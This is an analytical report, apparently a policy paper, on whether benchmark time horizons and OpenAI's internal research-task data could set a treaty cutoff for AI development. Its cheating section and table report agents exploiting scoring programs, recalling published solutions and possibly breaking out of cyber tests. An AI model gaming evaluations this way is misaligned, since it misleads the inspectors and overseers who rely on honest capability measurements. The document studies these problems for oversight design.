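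The authors unambiguously rejected both of the agents' papers. The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon dropped these on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and then never fundamentally changed course. Their own AI reviews identified many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of fixing them. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

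Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. But the agents gave up early and left budget unspent, and those findings don't depend on the reviewers' preferences. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-writes the newsletter, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and told MIT Technology Review that the poor results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

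These failures are strong evidence that the agents tested cannot do research without people, but much weaker evidence that AI cannot speed up research by people. A person who saw the agents' list of directions could have told them to keep pursuing the good ones.

### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI published its latest figures on 18 November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures cover tasks that people in the company's research organisation give to coding agents. A task counts as a success only if the agent finishes it on its own.

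| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied at least as much by kind of work as by task length. OpenAI's summary lists three activities. Press accounts of the full report, including TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), add others. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and the rest are specific activities.

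| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

Agents did best at watching and explaining, and worst at building things that have to work inside the company's systems. The low score for serving code is surprising because agents' longest measured horizons are in programming. Much of the difference is probably because METR tasks are self-contained, while serving code has to fit a large system that other people keep changing.

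Some outside evidence supports the high score on technical questions. OpenAI reported in September that fewer researchers were posting in one of its main internal help channels. Attendance had also fallen at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with failing experiments, and one team had stopped holding them.

### How OpenAI decides what counts as a success

The September report explains the method, which OpenAI has since updated. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and to sort the tasks by how long they would take a person. These times are estimates, unlike most of METR's human times on shorter tasks. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, along with any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

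Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can skew the results considerably. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks are also likely to include much of the work that needs judgement, so the remaining tasks would be tidier than the average research task.

Help from people matters even more. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. At that ratio, March's unaided success rate of 13% would correspond to at least 26% when researchers could step in. Researchers may also intervene because they have changed their minds, so some interventions may have little to do with the agent's ability.

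The hardest problem is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They have little reason to give an agent work they expect it to fail at, so the success rate on delegated tasks probably overstates how well agents would do on research as a whole. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The published success rates are therefore very weak evidence of whether agents could decide what to study.

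OpenAI also warns that changes in what researchers delegate can look like changes in ability. Suppose agents do only two kinds of work, monitoring (79% success) and serving code (25%). If monitoring grows from half of the tasks to 70%, the average success rate rises from 52% to 63% even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI's usage did shift in this direction between January and August, when the two activities with the highest success rates, technical help and monitoring, were among the fastest-growing uses.

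But researchers were also delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate if the tasks within each length band became harder too. Even the example's large shift between the two most different activities adds only 11 percentage points, about half of the real rise on two-to-four-hour tasks. Changes in what researchers delegated probably explain some of the improvement, but not all of it.

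A change in which tasks were delegated to agents probably didn't double the success rate in seven months on its own. Such changes would still be a serious problem for inspectors who relied on company records, because a developer close to the cutoff could lower its measured success rate by giving its agents tasks they can't do.

### Why researchers use agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite these success rates. In October, the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the 90th-percentile researcher's was worth $23,000 a day. Infobae reports that each researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. About two-thirds of the researchers have run four or more agents at once.

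A 35% success rate can be good enough to save a researcher time. Suppose a task would take the researcher six hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. Each attempt then saves an average of 2.1 hours of work (0.35 × 6) for half an hour of checking. The benefit disappears if checking takes more than about two hours. This is a real risk, since TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people then have to correct.

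The researchers value the help highly. In one small survey, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. A second survey asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These choices were hypothetical.

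People still come up with most of the main ideas. Researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

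The effect on OpenAI's overall progress looks small so far. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured 14 points a year across the industry since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two indices use different benchmarks, so the difference may not be real. METR estimated a doubling for Anthropic. Heavy use of agents therefore doesn't prove that research has sped up dramatically, and a cutoff based on usage or spending would be a poor substitute for one based on capability.

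### Naam's argument that benchmarks overstate horizons

Naam uses these company figures to argue that the well-known horizon charts are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that the horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks is about 16 minutes at an 80% success rate. He gets about nine minutes, also at 80%, from a similar chart for a single period that Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini Argon model.

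The benchmark side of his comparison comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with each gain of about five points on the index. Extending that pattern to newer models gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario overshoots by more than 100 times.

Naam attributes the gap to the need for mechanical scoring, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. The judgement tasks and the results for serving code support this explanation. The size of the gap is much less certain.

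METR didn't measure the nine-hour and six-hour figures. According to Naam, the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times OpenAI's internal figure. Newer models probably do better than Mythos Preview did, so the ratio may be higher than 15. But an error of five index points would halve or double his estimate.

The two sides may also base their times on different people. METR's times come from people new to the code, who can take 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long OpenAI's own researchers would take, a task it rates at 16 minutes could take 80 minutes to nearly five hours on METR's scale. Naam accepts that this difference could be as large as tenfold. Dividing the gap between the two sides by 10 leaves a gap of about three to four times, and dividing it by METR's full range of 5 to 18 leaves about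 two to eight times. If the classifier instead estimates how long a newcomer would take, this correction doesn't apply.

Some of the researchers' requests are also impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for these and for faulty tools, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to the size of that allowance. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β = 0.6, its 80% horizon is then less than half as long, while its 50% horizon shrinks by less than a quarter. If 20% are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is therefore the safer figure to take from workplace data.

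Vague requests are part of research work at AI companies. A good colleague asks what the sender meant, and an agent that guesses wrong has failed at an important part of the job. A drafter worried about AI replacing researchers should count those failures. They matter less for AI that speeds up research, because the researcher can rewrite the request.

### Whether real work is improving more slowly

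Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or AI 2027 would predict. If he is right, a cutoff on tidy tasks would keep moving further ahead of what agents can do at work.

OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks fit this poorly. If a horizon doubles every four months on a curve with β = 0.6, the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) at any fixed task length should rise 2.9-fold in seven months. Between March and October, the odds for OpenAI's agents rose 2.9-fold on two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour tasks. That is at least as fast as METR's recent trend, although changes in delegation may account for part of the rise.

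Both findings can be true, because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, flattening the curve. On a rough curve through the two bands, the 50% horizon more than doubles, to a little over two hours, while the 80% horizon stays near 15 minutes. The 80% figure is an extrapolation, because it is far shorter than any task in those bands. But one would expect a flatter curve if agents now fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague instructions or broken tools.

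Naam himself points out that exponential growth quickly closes gaps like these, and that even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes a little over two years. After allowing for different reference workers, the remaining two- to eightfold gap would take four months to a year to close. Agents would reach the same horizon on real research tasks within about a year of reaching it on METR's tasks, unless progress on real work is as slow as Naam's 80% figures suggest.

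## Checking whether a set of tasks can support a horizon figure

A logistic fit returns a horizon for almost any table of passes and failures, even when task length is unrelated to success. A technical body advising the states should therefore check each candidate suite before anyone argues about its horizon figure. The checks below are in the order the body would run them. If a suite fails the first, it has no meaningful horizon and the remaining checks don't matter.

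### Longer tasks must be harder for agents

In its cross-domain comparison, METR excluded a benchmark if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the human time multiplies an agent's odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at the 0.6 typical of METR's own tasks. With a shallow slope, small changes in the score cause large changes in the horizon. If an agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks rises from 50% to 55%, its horizon rises to about 10 hours at a slope of 0.6, but to 14 hours at 0.25.

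Video length fails this check. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that gentle decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. A treaty with an eight-hour cutoff on video length would have halted training when the best software horizons were still under an hour.

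To test whether long stretches of irrelevant footage explained this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 video questions with notes on how much footage each answer requires. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to answering a question. Longer software projects usually have more steps, though, and an agent can fail at any of them.

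In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. This is puzzling because price should roughly track the hours a job takes, and the skills resemble those in HCAST. Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that he still didn't know why. Price may be a poor guide to hours, since clients also pay for urgency. A technical body should therefore time people on a sample of such jobs before rejecting them. It should also test any substitute for human time, including price, before relying on it.

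On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the result depends on the model. Longer questions were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but the relation between length and difficulty weakened as models' scores approached the top. This is a serious problem for a treaty, because a suite could pass the check when states adopt it and fail once agents near the cutoff. The technical body would have to repeat the check for each new leading agent. On METR's software tasks, the relation was about equally steep for weak and strong models.

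Other studies support the software result. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from the models' results and then compares it with human time. The logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's three suites. On Cybench, a set of cyber tasks, the method's predicted times matched recorded human times less closely (R² of 0.45), although 92% of predictions were within a factor of two.

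Evidence for office work is weaker. OSWorld 2.0 could pass or fail METR's rule depending on which task lengths are included, because success rates fall only slightly until tasks take more than about two hours. Mertens and colleagues (2026), whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The research tasks that OpenAI gives its own agents do pass, since the October success rates of 46% and 35% imply a slope of about 0.46, but that estimate uses only two bands of task length.

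### The tasks must extend well past the cutoff

At a slope of 0.6, an agent's success rate falls to 20% only on tasks about five times as long as its horizon. To include tasks that agents usually fail, a suite for an eight-hour cutoff should therefore have tasks up to about 40 hours long, and a suite for a 40-hour cutoff should have tasks up to about 200 hours long.

METR's second collection falls short of this. It has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR's March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. At the usual slope, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would still complete 37% of 30-hour tasks, which helps explain why METR distrusts readings above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows METR's practice and leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend lines. Inspectors couldn't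 leave these models out, because they are the ones a halt agreement would most need to measure.

Gaps within the range also distort the horizon figure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. The model solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

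METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in a horizon figure, often a factor of two in either direction. Running each task more often does little to reduce that uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated attempts at the same task all passed or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A technical body with a limited budget should therefore add tasks before it adds runs.

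The horizon figure also depends on the shape of the curve. When METR tried other reasonable curves, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. A 35% cut would lower Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7.8, just below an eight-hour cutoff.

The standard curve is sensitive to failures on very short tasks because it predicts near-certain success on them, and agents occasionally fail. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. When there are few long tasks to constrain the other end, a shallower curve usually gives a longer 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. A developer could therefore bring an agent back below a cutoff by making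 it more reliable on short tasks.

One remedy is to use the same slope for every model. In METR's tests, this version best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope usually beat METR's original method.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted two kinds of curve to results on mathematical programming problems and got similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. That is good enough for comparing models, but a cutoff needs much more precision.

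The dispute is sharper for 80% horizons. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's alternative curves mostly lengthen the 80% horizon instead. Until statisticians settle this, an 80% cutoff is riskier than a 50% one, even though 80% sounds closer to dependable work.

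### Equal ratios should mean equal steps in difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. This suggests that tenfold rises in a horizon are not all equally big advances, though negotiators will naturally assume they are.

The main model gives each AI an ability score and each task a difficulty score. It relates the time a task takes humans to the task's difficulty, using a curve that can bend but can't slope downwards. The model also accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and for the tendency of repeated attempts to have the same result.

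To compare the flexible model with the straight-line version, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted both on four groups and predicted results on the fifth. The flexible model had the better average score on all 12 measures. Its advantage was concentrated among AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and most results for individual AI models were too uncertain to show a difference.

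On the flat stretch of the curve, a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more capable than one with a 4-minute horizon. For the strongest models, the flexible and straight-line curves gave almost the same results.

A cutoff of several hours on software tasks therefore passes this check, but one between 2 and 30 minutes would not. If states set a warning level at 3 minutes and the cutoff at 30, they would expect about 13 months between the two at a doubling time of four months, but a small improvement in ability could take an agent from one to the other. A cutoff for computer use could run into this problem, since the longest horizon on those tasks was only about 19 minutes in mid-2026. The flat stretch may be peculiar to METR's software tasks, but a technical body would have to rule out a similar stretch in other tasks before recommending a cutoff in that range for them.

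Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could have another flat or unusually steep stretch beyond 30 hours. If difficulty barely rose between 40 and 160 hours, an agent that reached a 40-hour horizon would already be close to a 160-hour one, and a cutoff at 80 hours would leave states almost no time to react. They suggest plotting difficulty against human time whenever a suite gains longer tasks. For the relation to be useful, they say, human time should explain at least as much of the variation in difficulty as it leaves unexplained.

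Kwa and colleagues note that when analysts estimate task difficulty from every agent's results, one agent's score may depend on how the others perform. Under a treaty, an agent could then cross the cutoff because inspectors had tested a different agent. METR's original method avoids this by fitting each agent separately. States could get most of the benefit of both methods by estimating the difficulty curve once and keeping it fixed until a scheduled review.

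The reanalysis also partly supports METR's figures. Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than their own revised horizons did. METR's figures therefore seem to track ability well even where the conversion into human time is poor. A cutoff based on them would probably take effect at a fairly consistent level of ability, although the number of minutes or hours might be misleading.

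### The agreement must specify whose time counts

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code to do the same work. If inspectors kept an eight-hour cutoff but switched from contractors' times to maintainers', agents would cross it 9 to 17 months later, assuming horizons double every four months. Those ratios come from one organisation's code and may differ elsewhere. But even at the low end, the effect is larger than the usual uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

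Witkin objects to the size of METR's sample and to how METR recruited and paid the people in it. He estimates that METR used about three successful attempts per task to set the HCAST times. It recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so those who worked slowly earned more. If this made the human times too long, it also made the agents' horizons too long.

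METR also paid bonuses for speed, which partly offset the incentive to work slowly. By Witkin's own account, the fastest person to complete a task received their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on it. At $75 an hour and an average of four hours, the bonus would be $300, the same as four extra hours of wages. Because so few people attempted each task, many had a reasonable chance of winning the bonus. But someone with no chance of winning could still earn more by taking longer.

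In METR's January note, Kwa answered critics in general terms. He accepted that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's professionals, but argued that consistency mattered most. The tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, so even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time. But he passed on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the estimated times of long tasks could have distorted the acceleration METR reported for 2025.

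METR's reply to Witkin supports the trend in task horizons but not a specific cutoff, so Witkin's criticism matters more for a treaty that relies on one. A treaty body could openly recruit people in several countries to do the tasks and pay them a fixed fee for each task. The fee would remove the reward for working slowly, though it might tempt people to abandon hard tasks.

Individual human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated on average, because some tasks rank among the longest only because their times were overestimated. These overestimates lengthen the best agents' measured horizons.

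METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the human times, measuring the effect, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. METR considers the correction very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. It also tried capping all human times at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

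Another bias could affect even the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for the average person in the sample. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

Some alternative definitions of a horizon are even more sensitive to which people are timed. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which an agent's success curve meets the human one. This definition is too unstable to use in a treaty, because if well-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's sample on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes.

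### The score must resist cheating

An agent can pass a task without doing the intended work, either by recalling a published solution or by exploiting the scoring program. Witkin notes that about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. In METR's second collection, about 15% of the tasks are public, including all five of its RE-Bench problems.

METR tested for memorised solutions by recalculating the horizons without the public tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where the model succeeded much more often than its predecessor, including on one problem where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

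Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench solutions. METR thinks the results are genuine, because the model is unusually good at making programs run better. But a few public problems determined whether its estimated horizon was above or below eight hours. With the noise correction as well, the estimate falls to about 5 hours 20 minutes.

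Exploiting the scoring program can have a much larger effect. In June 2026, METR reported a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The two higher figures are far longer than METR's longest tasks, so they depend heavily on extrapolation.

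A simple example shows how the counting rule can matter this much. Suppose an agent attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. With a slope of 0.6, these results alone would give the following horizons:

| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 22 hours |
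| Count them as successes | 70% | 43 hours |

Counting cheating runs as failures is the natural rule, because the agent has not shown that it can do the work. But this can understate the agent's ability, since it might have succeeded honestly if there had been no shortcut. The rule also gives a developer close to the cutoff an incentive to build an agent that cheats often and gets caught. Leaving the runs out avoids counting them against the agent, but it may remove many of the long tasks that matter most.

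It is better to repair the loophole and run the task again. METR did some of this when it revised or removed tasks for its second collection. When there is no time for repairs, inspectors can calculate the horizon under all three rules. If every result is on the same side of the cutoff, the cheating doesn't affect the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed an eight-hour cutoff under every rule, but a 16-hour cutoff only under some of them.

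### How the candidate tasks perform

The ratings below are for a cutoff of around eight hours. They use METR's collections for software, OSWorld 2.0 for computer use, GPQA Diamond for science, the UK AI Security Institute's suite for most of the cyber ratings, and OpenAI's internal research tasks for real work. "Partly" means the tasks might be usable after repairs or with a wide margin of error.

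| Tasks | Longer means harder | Range | Equal steps | People timed | Resistance to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Pass | Partly: TH1.1 stops at 30 hours; TH2 has longer tasks | Pass from 30 minutes to 30 hours; uncertain beyond | Partly: skilled contractors, but mostly estimates for long tasks | Partly: the counting rule can change the result greatly |
| Computer use | Partly: many short tasks are hard for agents | Fail: no tasks over 6 hours | Unknown | Partly: two annotators recorded broad ranges | Partly: agents often bypass the visible interface |
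| Science | Fail for the best models | Fail: narrow range of question lengths | Unknown: results are too noisy | Partly: two experts gave times for each question | Partly: fixed answers, but guessing needs a correction |
| Cyber | Pass, with a weaker relation on Cybench | Fail: the longest task takes 12 hours and the best agents complete it | Unknown | Partly: experts timed on about a third of tasks | Partly: hidden text can prove success, but agents may break out of the test |
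| Real work | Pass, on two length bands | Fail: published bands stop at 8 hours | Unknown: too few bands | Fail: an AI classifier estimates the times | Fail: the developer selects the tasks and its classifier judges success |

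## Working out when the same cutoff is crossed on different tasks

A 40-hour cutoff, roughly a working week, could take effect in 2026 or in the late 2030s, depending on which tasks the states choose. The duty to stop depends only on the measured horizon, but negotiators also need a rough date so they know how much time they have to set up inspections and whether agents have already passed the proposed cutoff.

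### The crossing-time formula

If the best horizon is H today and doubles every D months, then after m months it is H × 2^(m/D). Setting this equal to the cutoff C and solving for m gives

months to cutoff = D × log₂(C / H)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and D is how long each one takes. The three illustrations below use a 40-hour cutoff and start in March 2026. The first uses a starting horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

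| Illustrative tasks | Horizon in March 2026 | Doubling time | Months to 40 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 16 hours | 4 months | 5 | August 2026 |
| Horizons 50 times shorter, same growth | 19 minutes | 4 months | 28 | July 2028 |
| Horizons 50 times shorter, slow growth | 19 minutes | 20 months | 139 | October 2037 |

In the first row, going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.32 doublings. The other two rows need almost seven. The last row combines the short horizons of computer use with the slow growth that METR found in driving, so it doesn't describe any real domain.

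Newer measurements suggest that the first date was about right. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on METR's updated tasks, GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, a month after the formula's date. The match is partly luck, because 16 hours was a lower bound and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

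In a separate estimate, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reached a similar figure. He used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces his chart. At the current pace, agents go from 30 hours to 40 in about six weeks, so a 40-hour software cutoff written now would take effect almost immediately, if agents haven't already crossed it.

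The formula assumes that D is constant, but it hasn't been. Lee's horizons for leading models imply a doubling time of about 6 months between GPT-4 and o1, just under 4 months between o1 and GPT-5, and 3 months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. These are rounded figures for single models, and the last is especially noisy, but a planner who had used the first value throughout would have expected every later cutoff to be crossed later than it was. *The Customer Is the Builder*, which finds a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, sensibly calls its projections an extrapolation and not a forecast.

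### Converting a cutoff between domains

States might want to express a software cutoff in terms of another kind of work. If horizons on that work are 50 times shorter, a 40-hour software cutoff corresponds to 48 minutes. METR found in 2025 that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, which would put the equivalent cutoff at 24 to 60 minutes.

If both horizons double at the same rate, agents reach 40 hours on software and 48 minutes on computer use at the same time. If the rates differ, the conversion goes out of date. With doubling times D₁ in the faster domain and D₂ in the slower one, the ratio between their horizons after m months is

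ratio = starting ratio × 2^(m/D₁ − m/D₂)

Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4 months on software tasks and every 8 months on computer-use tasks. The ratio of the software horizon to the computer-use horizon then doubles every 8 months. It rises from 50 to 100 in 8 months and to 400 in two years. At that point, a 40-hour horizon on software tasks would correspond to a 6-minute horizon on computer-use tasks.

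A treaty that kept the original 48-minute cutoff would take effect at different times depending on which measure inspectors used. From March 2026, agents would take 5 months to cross the software cutoff but 11 months to cross the supposedly equivalent computer-use cutoff.

The real growth rates are closer than that. The June 2026 estimate for computer use was 19 minutes, doubling about every 4 months, which implies about 32 minutes by September. Astra's software horizon was about 40 hours then, so the ratio was about 75. At doubling times of 3.6 and 4 months, the ratio would take three years to double. The starting ratio is a bigger problem here than its drift, because using 75 instead of 50 lowers the converted cutoff from 48 minutes to 32.

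Conversions into short task lengths have another weakness. If computer use has the flat stretch below 30 minutes that Fithian found in METR's tasks, agents' horizon could rise from 19 to 30 minutes after only a small improvement and then grow more slowly. If it doubled every 4 months up to 30 minutes and every 8 months after that, it would reach 40 hours in late 2030, about two years later than if it kept doubling every 4 months.

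Growth could also speed up. METR had data on too few short-horizon domains to tell whether they would catch up or stagnate. It also thought researchers may tend to publish benchmarks in domains that are about to progress quickly, which would make growth look faster than it is across all work. Even so, it considered horizons of days to weeks possible within five years in domains where agents at the time could manage only tasks of seconds or minutes.

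### A horizon for OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI publishes success rates for its internal research tasks, which can be turned into a rough horizon with the logistic curve from the first section. Taking the logarithm of the odds makes the curve a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

The two bands of task length are 2–4 and 4–8 hours. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart, so β is the difference between the two log odds.

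| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2.8 hours | 23% (log odds −1.21) | 46% (log odds −0.16) |
| Success at 5.7 hours | 13% (log odds −1.90) | 35% (log odds −0.62) |
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Doublings from 2.8 hours down to the horizon | 1.74 | 0.35 |
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |

The horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which is a doubling time of about 5 months.

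This calculation assumes that every task in a band has the midpoint length. It also fits a curve with two unknowns to only two points, so the fit is always exact and can't test whether the curve has the right shape. The weaknesses of OpenAI's data affect the result too, since the data depend on a classifier's time estimates and on which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

The March figure is less reliable than October's because 50 minutes is well below either band. If the true success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the March horizon would be 35 minutes and the doubling time 3.6 months. At 11%, they would be 66 minutes and 6.9 months. October's horizon falls inside the shorter band, and a similar change moves it by only a few minutes.

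Astra's benchmark horizon of about 40 hours is 18 times the October figure of 2.2 hours. The difference in whose time is measured could explain the whole gap. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long the company's own researchers would take, METR's 5- to 18-fold range would turn 2.2 hours into 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale. If the classifier already estimates a newcomer's time, the difference explains none of the gap.

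Naam argues that the gap is growing, but the fit can't be used to confirm or rule that out. The answer depends on which model OpenAI's researchers were using in March. The early version of Mythos Preview that METR tested that month had a horizon of 16 hours or more, at least 19 times OpenAI's March horizon, so by that comparison the gap has hardly changed. But Mythos Preview is Anthropic's model. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December, had a horizon of about 6 hours, only 7 times OpenAI's March figure. Measured from there, the gap more than doubled by October.

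### Crossing dates with the newest figures

| Tasks | Latest 50% horizon | Doubling time | Months to 40 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 40 hours (September 2026) | 3.6 months | About 0 | Autumn 2026 |
| Cyber | About 3 hours (February 2026) | 5.7 months | 21 | November 2027 |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 2.2 hours (October 2026) | 5 months | 21 | July 2028 |
| Visual computer use | 19 minutes (June 2026) | 4 months | 28 | October 2028 |
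| Driving | About 100 minutes (mid-2025) | 20 months | 92 | Early 2033 |

The cyber date is probably too late. It starts from the Lyptus study's estimate for models released in February 2026, and Mythos Preview later completed every task of eight hours or more in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The driving date is based on Tesla owners' experience in 2025. If the unconfirmed figure for Waymo is correct, Waymo has already passed 40 hours.

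The crossing date for OpenAI's tasks could be anywhere from January 2028 to March 2029, given the uncertainty in the March horizon. If the classifier estimates how long insiders would take, converting its estimates to newcomers' times moves the crossing to July 2027 at the latest, and possibly to October 2026. Negotiators would therefore gain a lot from asking OpenAI which kind of worker's time its classifier estimates.

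Contest mathematics and science questions give no meaningful date for crossing a 40-hour cutoff, because no single question on these tests takes anyone close to 40 hours. Inspectors would therefore have no questions they could use to check the crossing. METR's ranges for 2025, horizons of 50 to 200 minutes doubling every 2 to 6 months, would put it between 7 and 34 months after the measurement.

### Whether the horizon or the doubling time matters more

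An error in H shifts the crossing date by the same amount for every cutoff. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, agents need one fewer doubling and reach the cutoff D months sooner. An error in D shifts the date more for higher cutoffs, because it applies to every remaining doubling.

According to ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the horizons themselves could be wrong by slightly more than a factor of two in either direction. METR's published values for D on its January collection range from 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024 to 196 days (6.4 months) for models since 2019. The table changes one input at a time and shows the months to each cutoff, counted from September 2026 for software and June 2026 for computer use.

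| Cutoff | Central estimate | H twice as high | H half as high | D = 2.9 months | D = 6.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours, software | 3.6 | 0 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 160 hours, software | 7.2 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 12.8 |
| 2,000 hours, software | 20.3 | 16.7 | 23.9 | 16.4 | 36.1 |
| 40 hours, computer use | 27.9 | 23.9 | 31.9 | 20.2 | 44.7 |

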